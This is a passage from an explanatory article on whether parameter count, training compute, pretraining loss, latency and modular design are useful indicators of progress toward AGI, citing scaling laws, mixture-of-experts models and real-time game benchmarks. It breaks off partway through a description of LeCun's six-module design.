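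## Does a higher parameter count mean a more capable model?

Parameter counts might help a forecaster compare one model with another, even though counting synapses doesn't show how many parameters an AGI would need. The heads of AI companies disagree about whether parameter counts are useful for comparing models.

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at an MIT event that there had been "way too much focus on parameter count". VentureBeat reports that this focus reminded him of the gigahertz race of the 1990s and 2000s, when chipmakers competed to advertise the highest clock speed. He thought the era of giant models was ending. *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) reports that he preferred to focus on capability, with fewer parameters if possible.

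In November 2025 Elon Musk told an investment conference that his company's next large model, Grok 5, would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 4. He gave it about a 10% chance of being AGI.

Altman's comparison of parameter count to clock speed is a good one, partly because a faster clock does make a chip faster if the design is the same. Buyers went wrong when they compared clock speeds across different designs, since one chip might do more per tick than another. Parameter count has a similar problem because developers keep changing how they build and train models.

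### What became of Grok 5

Musk said in August 2025 that Grok 5 had "a shot at being true AGI". *Grok-5* (Buntz, 2025) compared the model to the Japanese battleship Yamato, perhaps the largest ever built, which aircraft carriers had made obsolete before it fired a shot.

Grok 5 can't yet show whether either of them is right, because it hasn't been released. Musk first planned to release it by the end of 2025, and then in early 2026. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that it was still unreleased on 7 December 2026. In April Musk said the company was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he didn't say which would become Grok 5. His engineers also spent six to eight months rewriting their training software. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited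 Rollout* (2026) reports that Musk partly blamed this rewrite for the delay to a smaller update, Grok 4.8. In November he admitted that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and said Grok 5 should beat it, perhaps in two or three months.

The company's Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, counts against judging models by size. Axios' *Scoop* describes it as the company's smartest model yet, but according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), it has 1.5 trillion parameters, half Musk's figure for Grok 4.

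### Why size once tracked ability

The simplest way to see what extra parameters achieve is to measure how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure, called loss, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "chocolate" 20%, its loss on that token is −ln(0.2) ≈ 1.61. If it gives "chocolate" 50%, the loss is 0.69. The loss on a text is the average over all its tokens, and a lower loss means better prediction.

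In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published a formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters that has trained on *D* tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the part that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The middle term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the loss from having too little text. DeepMind had two models that fit the formula well, Gopher and Chinchilla:

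| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (operations) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from too few parameters | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from too little text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and used about the same training compute, but its loss was slightly lower. It also did better on most of DeepMind's tests, and scored more than seven percentage points higher on the MMLU exam.

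Gopher was short of text, and more parameters would hardly have helped. With infinitely many, its loss would have been 1.69 + 0.251 ≈ 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's. (Epoch AI refitted the constants in 2024. With its version the infinite model comes out slightly ahead of Chinchilla, but the real Gopher is still behind.)

This explains why size had been such a good guide until then. GPT-3 and Gopher both trained on about 300 billion tokens, as did several other large models of the time. When models train on the same amount of text, they differ mainly in size, and the larger ones also get more training compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had encouraged this approach in 2020, when they published scaling laws and recommended using many parameters for relatively little text. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, told VentureBeat in 2023 that the field may have made models larger than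 necessary.

Chinchilla's recipe was about 20 tokens for each parameter, so 100 times the compute goes into a model with only 10 times the parameters.

### Why the leading models shrank

Even that slower growth stopped for a while. Erdil (2024) notes in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the largest models grew from 117 million parameters with GPT-1 to 175 billion with GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion with GPT-4. If the trend since GPT-3 had continued, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Instead, the best models at that time were probably about a tenth the size of GPT-4.

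Companies don't publish these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from prices and serving speeds, and says the figure for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The sizes of open models are public. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, both did better on benchmarks overall than the original GPT-4.

Chinchilla accounts for some of the shrinkage, and much of the rest came from ChatGPT's popularity. A company pays to train a model once but pays to run it every time somebody uses it, and the running cost is proportional to the number of parameters in use. By DeepMind's formula, a model with 35 billion parameters would match Chinchilla's loss after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. If each model then processed 10 trillion tokens for customers, the smaller one would use about 40% less compute for training and use combined.

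Developers also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one, for instance on text the large one wrote. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way. If so, a capable small model doesn't show that large ones are unnecessary, because the developer may have needed a large one to train it.

Written reasoning, which improves answers without adding parameters, also made cheap, fast models more attractive. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees, its price and speed per token matter much more.

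Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking. The switch to Chinchilla's recipe could happen only once, and very small models may lose track of long tasks or miss complex patterns, however long they reason. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. This is hard to check, but sizes have clearly risen again in places:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Source of the figure |
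|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | outside estimate |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | Erdil |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | Erdil |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 3 trillion | Musk |
| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | 1.5 trillion | Musk |
| GLM-5.4 | 2026 | 750 billion | 新智元 |
| Grok 5 | unreleased | 6 or 10 trillion | Musk |

Altman was therefore right about the next year or two, but the era of giant models didn't end. AI improved quickly in 2023 and 2024, yet a forecaster who measured progress by parameter count would have concluded that it was getting worse.

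Cost may still limit model size. Erdil estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters could run on 2024 hardware for about $3,000 per million tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o. At that price, using it might be nearly as expensive as hiring a person. He guessed that it would be better to spend the money on reasoning with models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters.

### Total and active parameters

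The phrase "6 trillion parameters" is also ambiguous. In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. In a mixture of experts, a small component called a router sends each token through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. The model then has a total parameter count, which determines how much memory it takes up, and a much smaller active count, which determines how much computation each token takes.

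Total and active parameter counts can rank models in opposite orders. Meta's Llama 3.1 is dense, meaning it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. It has about two and a half times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 in total, but only about one-thirteenth as many are active.

Companies tend to advertise a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count, which is larger than its active count. Buntz cites rumours that Grok 5 is such a model, and 新智元 notes that xAI has not announced Grok 5's active count or training compute. Without the active count, outsiders can't work out how much computation its 6 trillion parameters involve.

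Even the active parameter count is becoming less informative. Shortly before 7 December 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which sends each token through some of its layers repeatedly, adding computation without adding parameters. 新智元 reports a claim that the model, with 750 billion parameters, performs like one with 2 to 3 trillion.

### Skills compress better than facts

Some researchers base a "densing law" on improvements like these. They define a model's density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a reference family of models would need for the same benchmark scores. According to this law, the density of the best open models doubles about every 3.5 months.

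The law is hard to believe if taken literally over long periods. Doubling every 3.5 months would give a gain of more than a thousandfold in three years, so a model with 56 million parameters in 2026, half the size of GPT-1, would match one with 70 billion from 2023. People often illustrate the law with a 2026 model that needs 7 billion parameters to do this, but that is only a tenfold gain, which means doubling about every 11 months. Density can't rise at the faster pace indefinitely, and some of the measured gains may come from developers training small models for the benchmarks. Still, small models have clearly become much more capable.

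*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* argues that smaller models can match larger ones in skills but not in factual knowledge. The study tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. An easier question might concern a famous place, while the hardest include the founding years of little-known institutions and the specialities of rarely cited computer scientists. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count, and a straight line accounts for 91% of the variation (R² = 0.91).

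Among models of the same size, factual accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the densing law applied to facts, it would have risen by about 1.3 points a month, or 31 points over two years instead of 3.

Information theory suggests why a model needs more parameters to store more facts. Someone who knows only that a university opened between 1500 and 2025 has about 500 possible years to choose from. Identifying the right one takes about nine bits of information, which reasoning can't supply. Language models can store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, so each founding year needs about three to five parameters' worth of storage, and a billion such facts would need a few billion parameters.

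Addition, unlike an isolated fact, can be learned as a general method. A table with the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, but the method children learn at school fits in a few lines and also works for larger numbers. A model that learns the method doesn't need the table. Better training can therefore make a small network better at arithmetic or programming, but storing a fact such as an obscure museum's opening date still takes up space.

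In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters also predicted factual knowledge better than active parameters did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This makes sense because a fact can be stored in an expert that the router rarely uses and still be available when a question requires it.

The strong fit is slightly less impressive than it sounds. The largest model in the study is almost 12,000 times the size of the smallest, and over such a range even a rough relationship produces a high R². The study's estimates of a model's size from its answers have a 90% margin of error of a factor of three in either direction. The study also excluded any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This removes ambiguous questions but also favours those on which larger models do better. Neither problem obviously explains why newer models had no advantage over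 older ones of the same size.

The study's estimates suggest that several companies' models, whose sizes are undisclosed, could plausibly have more than 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of the largest open model tested. This fits the view that leading models have grown again since 2024.

So parameter count is a reasonable indicator of how much a model knows, but knowledge is where AI needs to improve least. GPT-5 already scored nine of the ten points for general knowledge in the test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, and zero for storing new long-term memories. A model can also look facts up. Making it ten times larger would let it answer more questions about obscure subjects, but there is no similar evidence that it would supply the abilities still missing.

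### Training compute

Training compute avoids some of these problems because it depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. It correctly puts Gopher and Chinchilla close together, whereas parameter count puts Gopher far ahead.

But developers also learn to do more with the same compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 23 over three years, though the interval allows anything from 6 to almost 150. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore differ greatly in capability if one is three years newer.

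### Pretraining loss

A forecaster could instead measure what the parameters, text and algorithms achieve together, using the model's loss (its prediction error) after pretraining, the main phase of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls progress in this kind of prediction the key to understanding advances in AI. He published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on some of the company's own code that it had kept out of training.

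overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. (They aren't comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94, because code is more predictable than ordinary text.)

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

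The steeper slope since February may not reflect a lasting change of pace. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, the slope would partly reflect catching up, and extrapolating it would be a mistake. This seems plausible, especially as the steep part covers less than a year. Data from other companies would help to test it. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effects of better algorithms from those of larger training runs.

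The flat part of the curve is a bigger problem for using loss as an indicator. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone, the time horizon that METR measured grew about sixtyfold, one of the fastest improvements in the history of AI.

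Most of that improvement came after pretraining, from reinforcement learning and written reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are from Epoch's index, as they appear to be, the gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

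Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models' scores rose by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (52%, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%) didn't depend on lower pretraining loss. Ivanov isn't sure whether the same proportion holds for the leading companies' models.

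Comparing losses between companies is also difficult, because models split text into tokens differently. If one model divides a file into 100 tokens and has an average loss of 0.9, its total loss is 90. A model that predicts the same file equally well but divides it into 90 longer tokens has an average loss of 1.0, so it looks worse. OpenAI changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it's unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If they don't, the flat part of the curve may hide some real progress.

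The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different concern, that newer models may do better on OpenAI's test because their training includes more code. Ivanov's results offer some reassurance. He corrected the open models' losses for differences in tokens, and reached much the same conclusions whether he measured them on web pages, code or a mixture of other texts.

Loss is useful as an early warning because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and Kaplan says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It is much harder to say what a given loss means in practice. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki has now offered a prediction for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but its key term, "transformative", is vague enough that people could easily disagree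 about whether it came true.

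## Is latency a sign of general intelligence?

Latency is weak evidence of general intelligence. It depends partly on a model's size, but a company can also reduce it by moving the model to better chips, which doesn't make the model more intelligent. Speed still matters in some tasks, where a correct answer is useless if it comes late, and some accounts of general intelligence mention it, such as Gubrud's definition and Newell's list.

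### Four kinds of speed

People use "latency" and "speed" for at least four different quantities:

- Time to first token is how long a model takes to start answering.
- Tokens per second is how fast it writes once it has started.
- Time to finish is how long the whole task takes, including any reasoning the user doesn't see.
- Reaction time is how long the system takes to act on an event in a changing environment.

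They depend on different things. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, so the time to first token depends mostly on how much arithmetic the chips can do. It has to write its answer one token at a time, which depends mostly on how fast the chips can read their memory, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains. For a task without tools,

time to finish ≈ time to first token + tokens written / tokens per second

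Suppose two models start writing after one second and give a 500-token answer. Model A writes 100 tokens a second but first reasons for 10,000 tokens, so it takes 106 seconds. Model B writes 50 tokens a second but reasons for 1,000 tokens, so it takes 31 seconds. Model A takes more than three times as long even though it writes twice as fast.

Reaction time also matters because the situation can change before an action takes effect. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of Snake in which turning left was safe when the model saw the board. The model took 824 milliseconds to reply, but the game moved every 667 milliseconds, so the snake had gone down a square by the time it turned, and it hit a deadly object.

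### Speed in the AGI Score

The best argument for treating speed as a sign of general intelligence comes from psychology. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory includes both processing speed and the speed of reactions and decisions among its broad human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore make speed a tenth of their AGI Score, with ten tests worth one point each. A system earns a point if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, and time it spends "thinking" counts against it.

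Some of these tests are easy to run on a language model. For example, a grader can measure reading speed by timing how long the model takes to produce its first token after a 100,000-token prompt. Other tests involve saying "beep" whenever a speaker uses the letter Q, or drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 30 seconds.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 each got three points, for reading, writing and arithmetic. Both got zero for searching, comparing items side by side, simple reactions, reactions that require a choice, spotting small differences, judging which of two things is larger, and moving a pointer.

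These scores are hard to interpret. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need about five hours for a 100,000-token prompt. A model can read it in under a minute, but earns the same single point as if it had only matched the person's speed. Many of the missing points have more to do with vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked and GPT-5 had only in a slow form, than with speed. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the rest of the AGI Score more than doubled while the speed score stayed the same. This comparison covers only two models on a coarse scale, but it gives no sign that speed improves with the other abilities.

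Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind propose measuring speed separately from their ten faculties because it depends on hardware. But they accept that speed is also partly cognitive, since a system with a better way of thinking about a problem will solve it sooner. The formula above helps to separate these two influences. The number of tokens a model needs depends on how it thinks, while the number it writes per second depends mostly on its size and the chips it runs on. If one system needs 500 tokens for a problem and another needs 50,000, that difference may well reflect intelligence.

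### What limits tokens per second

To write one token, the hardware has to read all the model's active parameters from memory. For a single user, and if nothing else slows it down,

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth / (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

where memory bandwidth is how much data the hardware can read per second. A model with 200 billion active parameters at one byte each has to read 200 gigabytes per token. On hardware that reads 40 terabytes a second, it can write at most 200 tokens a second. A model with 20 billion active parameters could write 2,000.

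Doubling the bandwidth would let the larger model write 400 tokens a second, but its answers would be the same. The smaller model is ten times as fast, but it is probably less capable if the developer trained both the same way.

Real systems fall well short of these speeds. Epoch AI compared a similar calculation with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, on Nvidia chips. The calculation best matched the runs with the chips using about 30% of their bandwidth and losing another 5 milliseconds per token to communication and other delays. With those figures, the larger model in the example would write about 46 tokens a second and the smaller one about 150, so a tenfold difference in size would make only about a threefold difference in speed.

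Dividing a model among more chips gives each chip less to read, but the chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer of the network. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates that GPT-4 would run fastest on about 173 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 56 tokens a second, and that more chips would slow it down. When each model runs on the number of chips that makes it fastest, the time per token grows roughly with the square root of the parameter count. Google's PaLM models fit this rule well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. By Erdil's formula, doubling the memory bandwidth of every chip would make a large model only about 26% faster, because the chips would still have to wait for one another.

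Software can also make models faster. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping the guesses that match its own predictions. Epoch AI estimates that the best versions make text generation about three times as fast.

Two products from February 2026 show why a speed-up alone is hard to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced faster versions of their coding models, but they used different methods, as Goedecke points out in *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*. Anthropic served the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 170 tokens a second instead of 65, and Willison (2026) puts the price at six times the normal rate. OpenAI went from 65 tokens a second to more than 1,000 by offering a different and notably less capable model.

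### Inferring size from speed

Erdil estimated the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by applying this reasoning in reverse, from speed and price to size. In late 2024 OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo generated at most about 55 tokens a second and cost $30 per million. Erdil calculated how quickly and cheaply a company could run GPT-4, and hypothetical smaller versions of it, on chips that cost $3 an hour. A version about an eighth of GPT-4's size seemed to fit GPT-4o's speed and price, which gave the estimate of 200 billion parameters.

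Erdil's estimate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's size depended on its price as well as its speed. Sonnet generated about 60 tokens a second, and a very well-tuned system might have run even the original GPT-4 that fast while breaking even at Sonnet's price. Erdil guessed 400 billion parameters for Sonnet partly because he assumed Anthropic was charging well above its costs.

Estimating a model's size from its speed alone can give a badly wrong answer. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* reports that this model has 49 billion active parameters and writes 78 tokens a second. For the hardware in the example, which reads 40 terabytes a second, the simple formula would imply about 510 billion active parameters at one byte each, roughly ten times the true number. One reason is that companies serve many users at once. In a mixture of experts, different users' tokens need different experts, so the chips may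 have to read nearly all of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters at each step. Companies can also choose a lower speed to save money. Opus 4.6 is sold at two speeds, and the square-root rule would give it two sizes that differ almost sevenfold.

### Better answers often take longer

Reasoning models improved AI's abilities by taking longer to answer. The first came out in September 2024, when the best score on Epoch AI's index began rising by 14 points a year. Epoch AI found that scores rose by only 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. Part of that difference may be because companies put most of their effort into reasoning models. But the same model also tends to do better on hard problems when it uses more computation to answer, as o3 did on ARC-AGI-1.

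Boaz Barak pointed out in 2022 that a chain of reasoning with *K* steps takes about *K* times as many runs of the model, even if the final answer is a single token. At 65 tokens a second, 50,000 tokens of reasoning take almost 13 minutes. A forecaster who treated faster answers as a sign of progress would have counted reasoning models as a setback.

The AGI Score has the same conflict. Making a model answer immediately might raise its reaction time score but would probably lower its reasoning score. Ideally a system would answer easy questions at once and think longer about hard ones. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which is meant to do this.

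### Cars and robots

Some tasks limit how long a system can take. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to identify hazards quickly as well as correctly. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 14 metres every second, so if it takes two seconds to recognise a pedestrian, it travels about 28 metres in that time.

Gato, a DeepMind system, was less capable than it might have been because it had to be fast. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained it as a single network on 604 tasks. With the same parameters, it could play Atari games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. The arm ran at 20 steps a second, which left Gato 50 milliseconds per step to process the latest images and generate an action token by token. Reed and colleagues therefore limited it to about 1.2 billion parameters, although Google had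 already built a language model with 540 billion.

Tests by Reed and colleagues suggested that Gato's size limited its performance. They compared versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better after the same amount of training. Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size that trained only on Atari did so in 44. The researchers thought a larger Gato might do better, and expected improvements in hardware to make larger models practical for robots.

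Models for robots did grow. *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines* (2024) lists RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, and PaLM-E, with 562 billion. Engineers can also combine a large, slow model that plans with a smaller, faster one that controls the movements, so the large model doesn't have to respond 20 times a second. Judgments about the prospects for general-purpose agents based on Gato's scores therefore partly reflected the speed of the chips available in 2022.

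### When the game keeps running

Most tests of AI agents pause while the model thinks. *System1-Arena* (2026) notes that this is true of most benchmarks for web agents, text games, customer support and coding. It is also true of ARC-AGI-3. A model that takes a minute over each move can therefore score as well on these tests as one that takes a second.

Several studies have tested models in real time, without pausing the task while the model responds. *Orak* (2025) tested three models on the strategy game *StarCraft II*. On the easy level, all three had perfect scores when the game paused while they responded, but only GPT-4o kept its perfect score in real time. GPT-4o took 27 seconds per step, GPT-4o mini took 20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took 99. The fastest model, GPT-4o mini, therefore did worse than GPT-4o, which was slightly slower but more capable. On the hard level, all three scored zero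 in real time.

Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per reply, with Jev, which picks from a list of possible actions in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the games paused. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Speed alone did not produce high scores, though. All ten of the fast decision models they tested replied in under a second, and none averaged more than 16.62.

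Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, tried to separate slow chips from slow thinking. They gave models 50 games and web tasks, such as winning an auction before bidding closes, and ran them with three kinds of clock. One kept running in real time, another paused while the model thought, and a "token clock" moved forward one second for every 64 tokens the model wrote, regardless of how long it really took. These are some of the success rates:

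| Model | Clock | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | paused | 42% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | real time | 16% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | paused | 62% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | token clock | 44% | 30% |
| Kimi-K3 | token clock | 24% | 36% |

With the clock paused, more reasoning helped all six models that Tang and colleagues compared in this way, but with the clock running it helped some and hurt others. Each task counts for two percentage points, so GPT-5.6 Sol's drop from 16% to 8% is a difference of four tasks and could be chance. The effect of the clock is much clearer. At high effort, Opus 5 fell from 70% with the clock paused to 14% in real time. It scored 30% with the token clock, so slow servers can explain only part of the fall. Opus 5 also used too many tokens for the time available.

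The best model in real time had a 44% success rate. Tang and colleagues also tested 27 people, who succeeded in 72% of their attempts at the games, compared with 32% for the best AI. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the AI agents every 3 to 11 seconds. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and people only 7%, probably because people had to read unfamiliar rules under time pressure. So AI was faster at reading and people were faster at reacting, as in GPT-5's speed scores. The games may exaggerate AI's weakness, because the models saw only one picture per second while people watched the screen continuously.

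How much a delay matters depends on the task. *ROAR* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy in a multiplayer shooting game fell from 82% to 23% as the time between moves shrank. But *OmniGameArena* (2026) measured how long each model took to decide and added that delay back into its games, and only one of the four models it reports on did worse, while two improved. A poor result in one real-time game is therefore weak evidence about real-time tasks in general.

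### Is slowness a lack of intelligence?

Some of these failures come from bad judgment about time. In a game of Gomoku, a relative of noughts and crosses, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, then kept rechecking the coordinates until it had used 12.5 seconds. Faster chips would have let it move in time, but a sensible player would have stopped checking. Tang and colleagues used an AI judge to classify 2,326 failed attempts. The judge attributed 19% to reasoning for the wrong length of time, 13% to misjudging whether to act or wait, and 9% to not noticing that the situation had changed. Deciding how long to think is plausibly part of general intelligence, and measuring it requires a test in which time matters.

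This weakness may not last long. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) attributes it to training agents in environments that pause until they act, and proposes training under a running clock instead. Pan and colleagues got a large improvement without retraining the model. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's mistakes, tried out corrections in paused games, and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. Two rounds of this raised Jev's average score from 13.51 to 24.19. That score is still low, but the result shows that a fast system can use slow reasoning done in advance.

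### Speed and the effects of AI

Speed matters much more to someone forecasting AI's effects, because it helps determine how much work a capable system can do. A comment under *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* cites an Anthropic experiment in which AI systems did research for about $22 an hour. By the comment's estimate, $22 would buy at most about a million tokens at the price of Opus 4.6. If human thought runs at 13 tokens a second, a figure the comment takes from the *AI 2027* forecast, a person would need 2.67 working days to produce a million.

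That is probably too high for a single copy of the model. At 65 tokens a second, Opus 4.6 writes 234,000 tokens an hour, which would take a person five hours at the same rate of thought. If people think only as fast as they speak, which Barak puts at about 200 tokens a minute, the same output would take them almost 20 hours. Nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a human thought, so these figures are only a rough guide to how fast AI could work.

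A company can also use its chips to run many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones. Epoch AI estimated that all of Nvidia's newest generation of chips could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text each request contains. It estimated that this capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year. Extra copies help when the work divides into independent parts, but not when each step depends on the one before. A single 100-million-token chain of reasoning would take 18 days at 65 tokens a second, 7 days at 170, and 28 hours at 1,000. Two forecasters who agree about what AI can do could therefore disagree about how quickly it would finish a long research project. Faster chips also wouldn't shorten the project's waits for experiments and people's decisions.

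Faster chips can help developers train a better model, even though they don't change the answers of the one they run today. In reinforcement learning, a model has to finish its attempts at a task before the developer's software can adjust the parameters, so tokens per second limit how many rounds of training fit into a given time, as the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* points out. If each attempt takes 100,000 tokens and each round has to wait for the previous one, a month has room for about 1,300 rounds at 50 tokens a second and about 5,200 at 200.

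## Does general intelligence have to be modular?

A system's speed can change without any change to its design. The design might be a better indicator of progress if general intelligence requires a particular structure. Some researchers think an AGI must have distinct parts for functions such as perceiving, planning and remembering, as the human mind seems to. If they are right, a forecaster could check which parts are still missing. Others expect a single large network to develop whatever divisions it needs during training.

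### Three meanings of modularity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the idea of mental modules famous in 1983. A module in Fodor's sense deals with one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and has its own brain circuitry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine such features. The most important is encapsulation, which means that a module can't use what the rest of the mind knows while it works. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because their arrowheads point in different directions. They still look unequal after you have measured them, because your visual system can't use the measurement.

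Fodor thought that only perception and language were modular, and that the most general part of the mind, which we use to decide what to believe, was not. He argued that deciding what to believe can draw on anything a person knows, since even a fact about botany might matter to astronomy. A module couldn't do this because it has access to only a limited part of what the person knows.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that the mind is modular throughout, partly because reasoning would take impossibly long if it had to consult everything a person knows. One reply is that a system can access all its knowledge without searching all of it. Carruthers also means much less by "module" than Fodor did. He drops encapsulation and requires little more than that modules can break down separately and that their inner workings are hidden from the rest of the mind.

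Cognitive architectures are programs that model the whole mind with a fixed set of parts. Newell helped create one of them, Soar, in the 1980s, and Anderson developed ACT-R. In ACT-R, separate modules handle vision, movement, factual memory and the current goal, and a central set of if-then rules coordinates them. If the goal is to type the answer to 3 + 4, one rule requests the sum from memory. When memory returns 7, another rule sends the movement module a command to type it. When a Soar program can't determine its next step, it creates a subgoal of determining it, then stores the result as a new rule.

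An AI product can also be modular in the ordinary engineering sense. A chatbot might combine a language model with a search engine, a calculator and a store of notes from earlier chats, and engineers can replace any of the last three without retraining the model. A product can be modular in this sense whether or not the language model itself has distinct parts.

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model aren't specialized modules like those for vision or memory. A router chooses experts for each token, usually in every layer, so one sentence passes through many of them. Developers don't assign subjects to the experts, and they usually train the router to spread tokens evenly among them. When the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts that processed it. Developers adopted the design mainly for efficiency, as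 Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*.

### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has made the clearest case that human-level AI needs a particular structure. In 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems needed millions of practice runs in simulators and still drove less reliably. He thought the difference was that the teenager already has a "world model", an internal simulator that predicts, for instance, that a car may skid on snow. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes his design, which has six modules:

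- The configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand.
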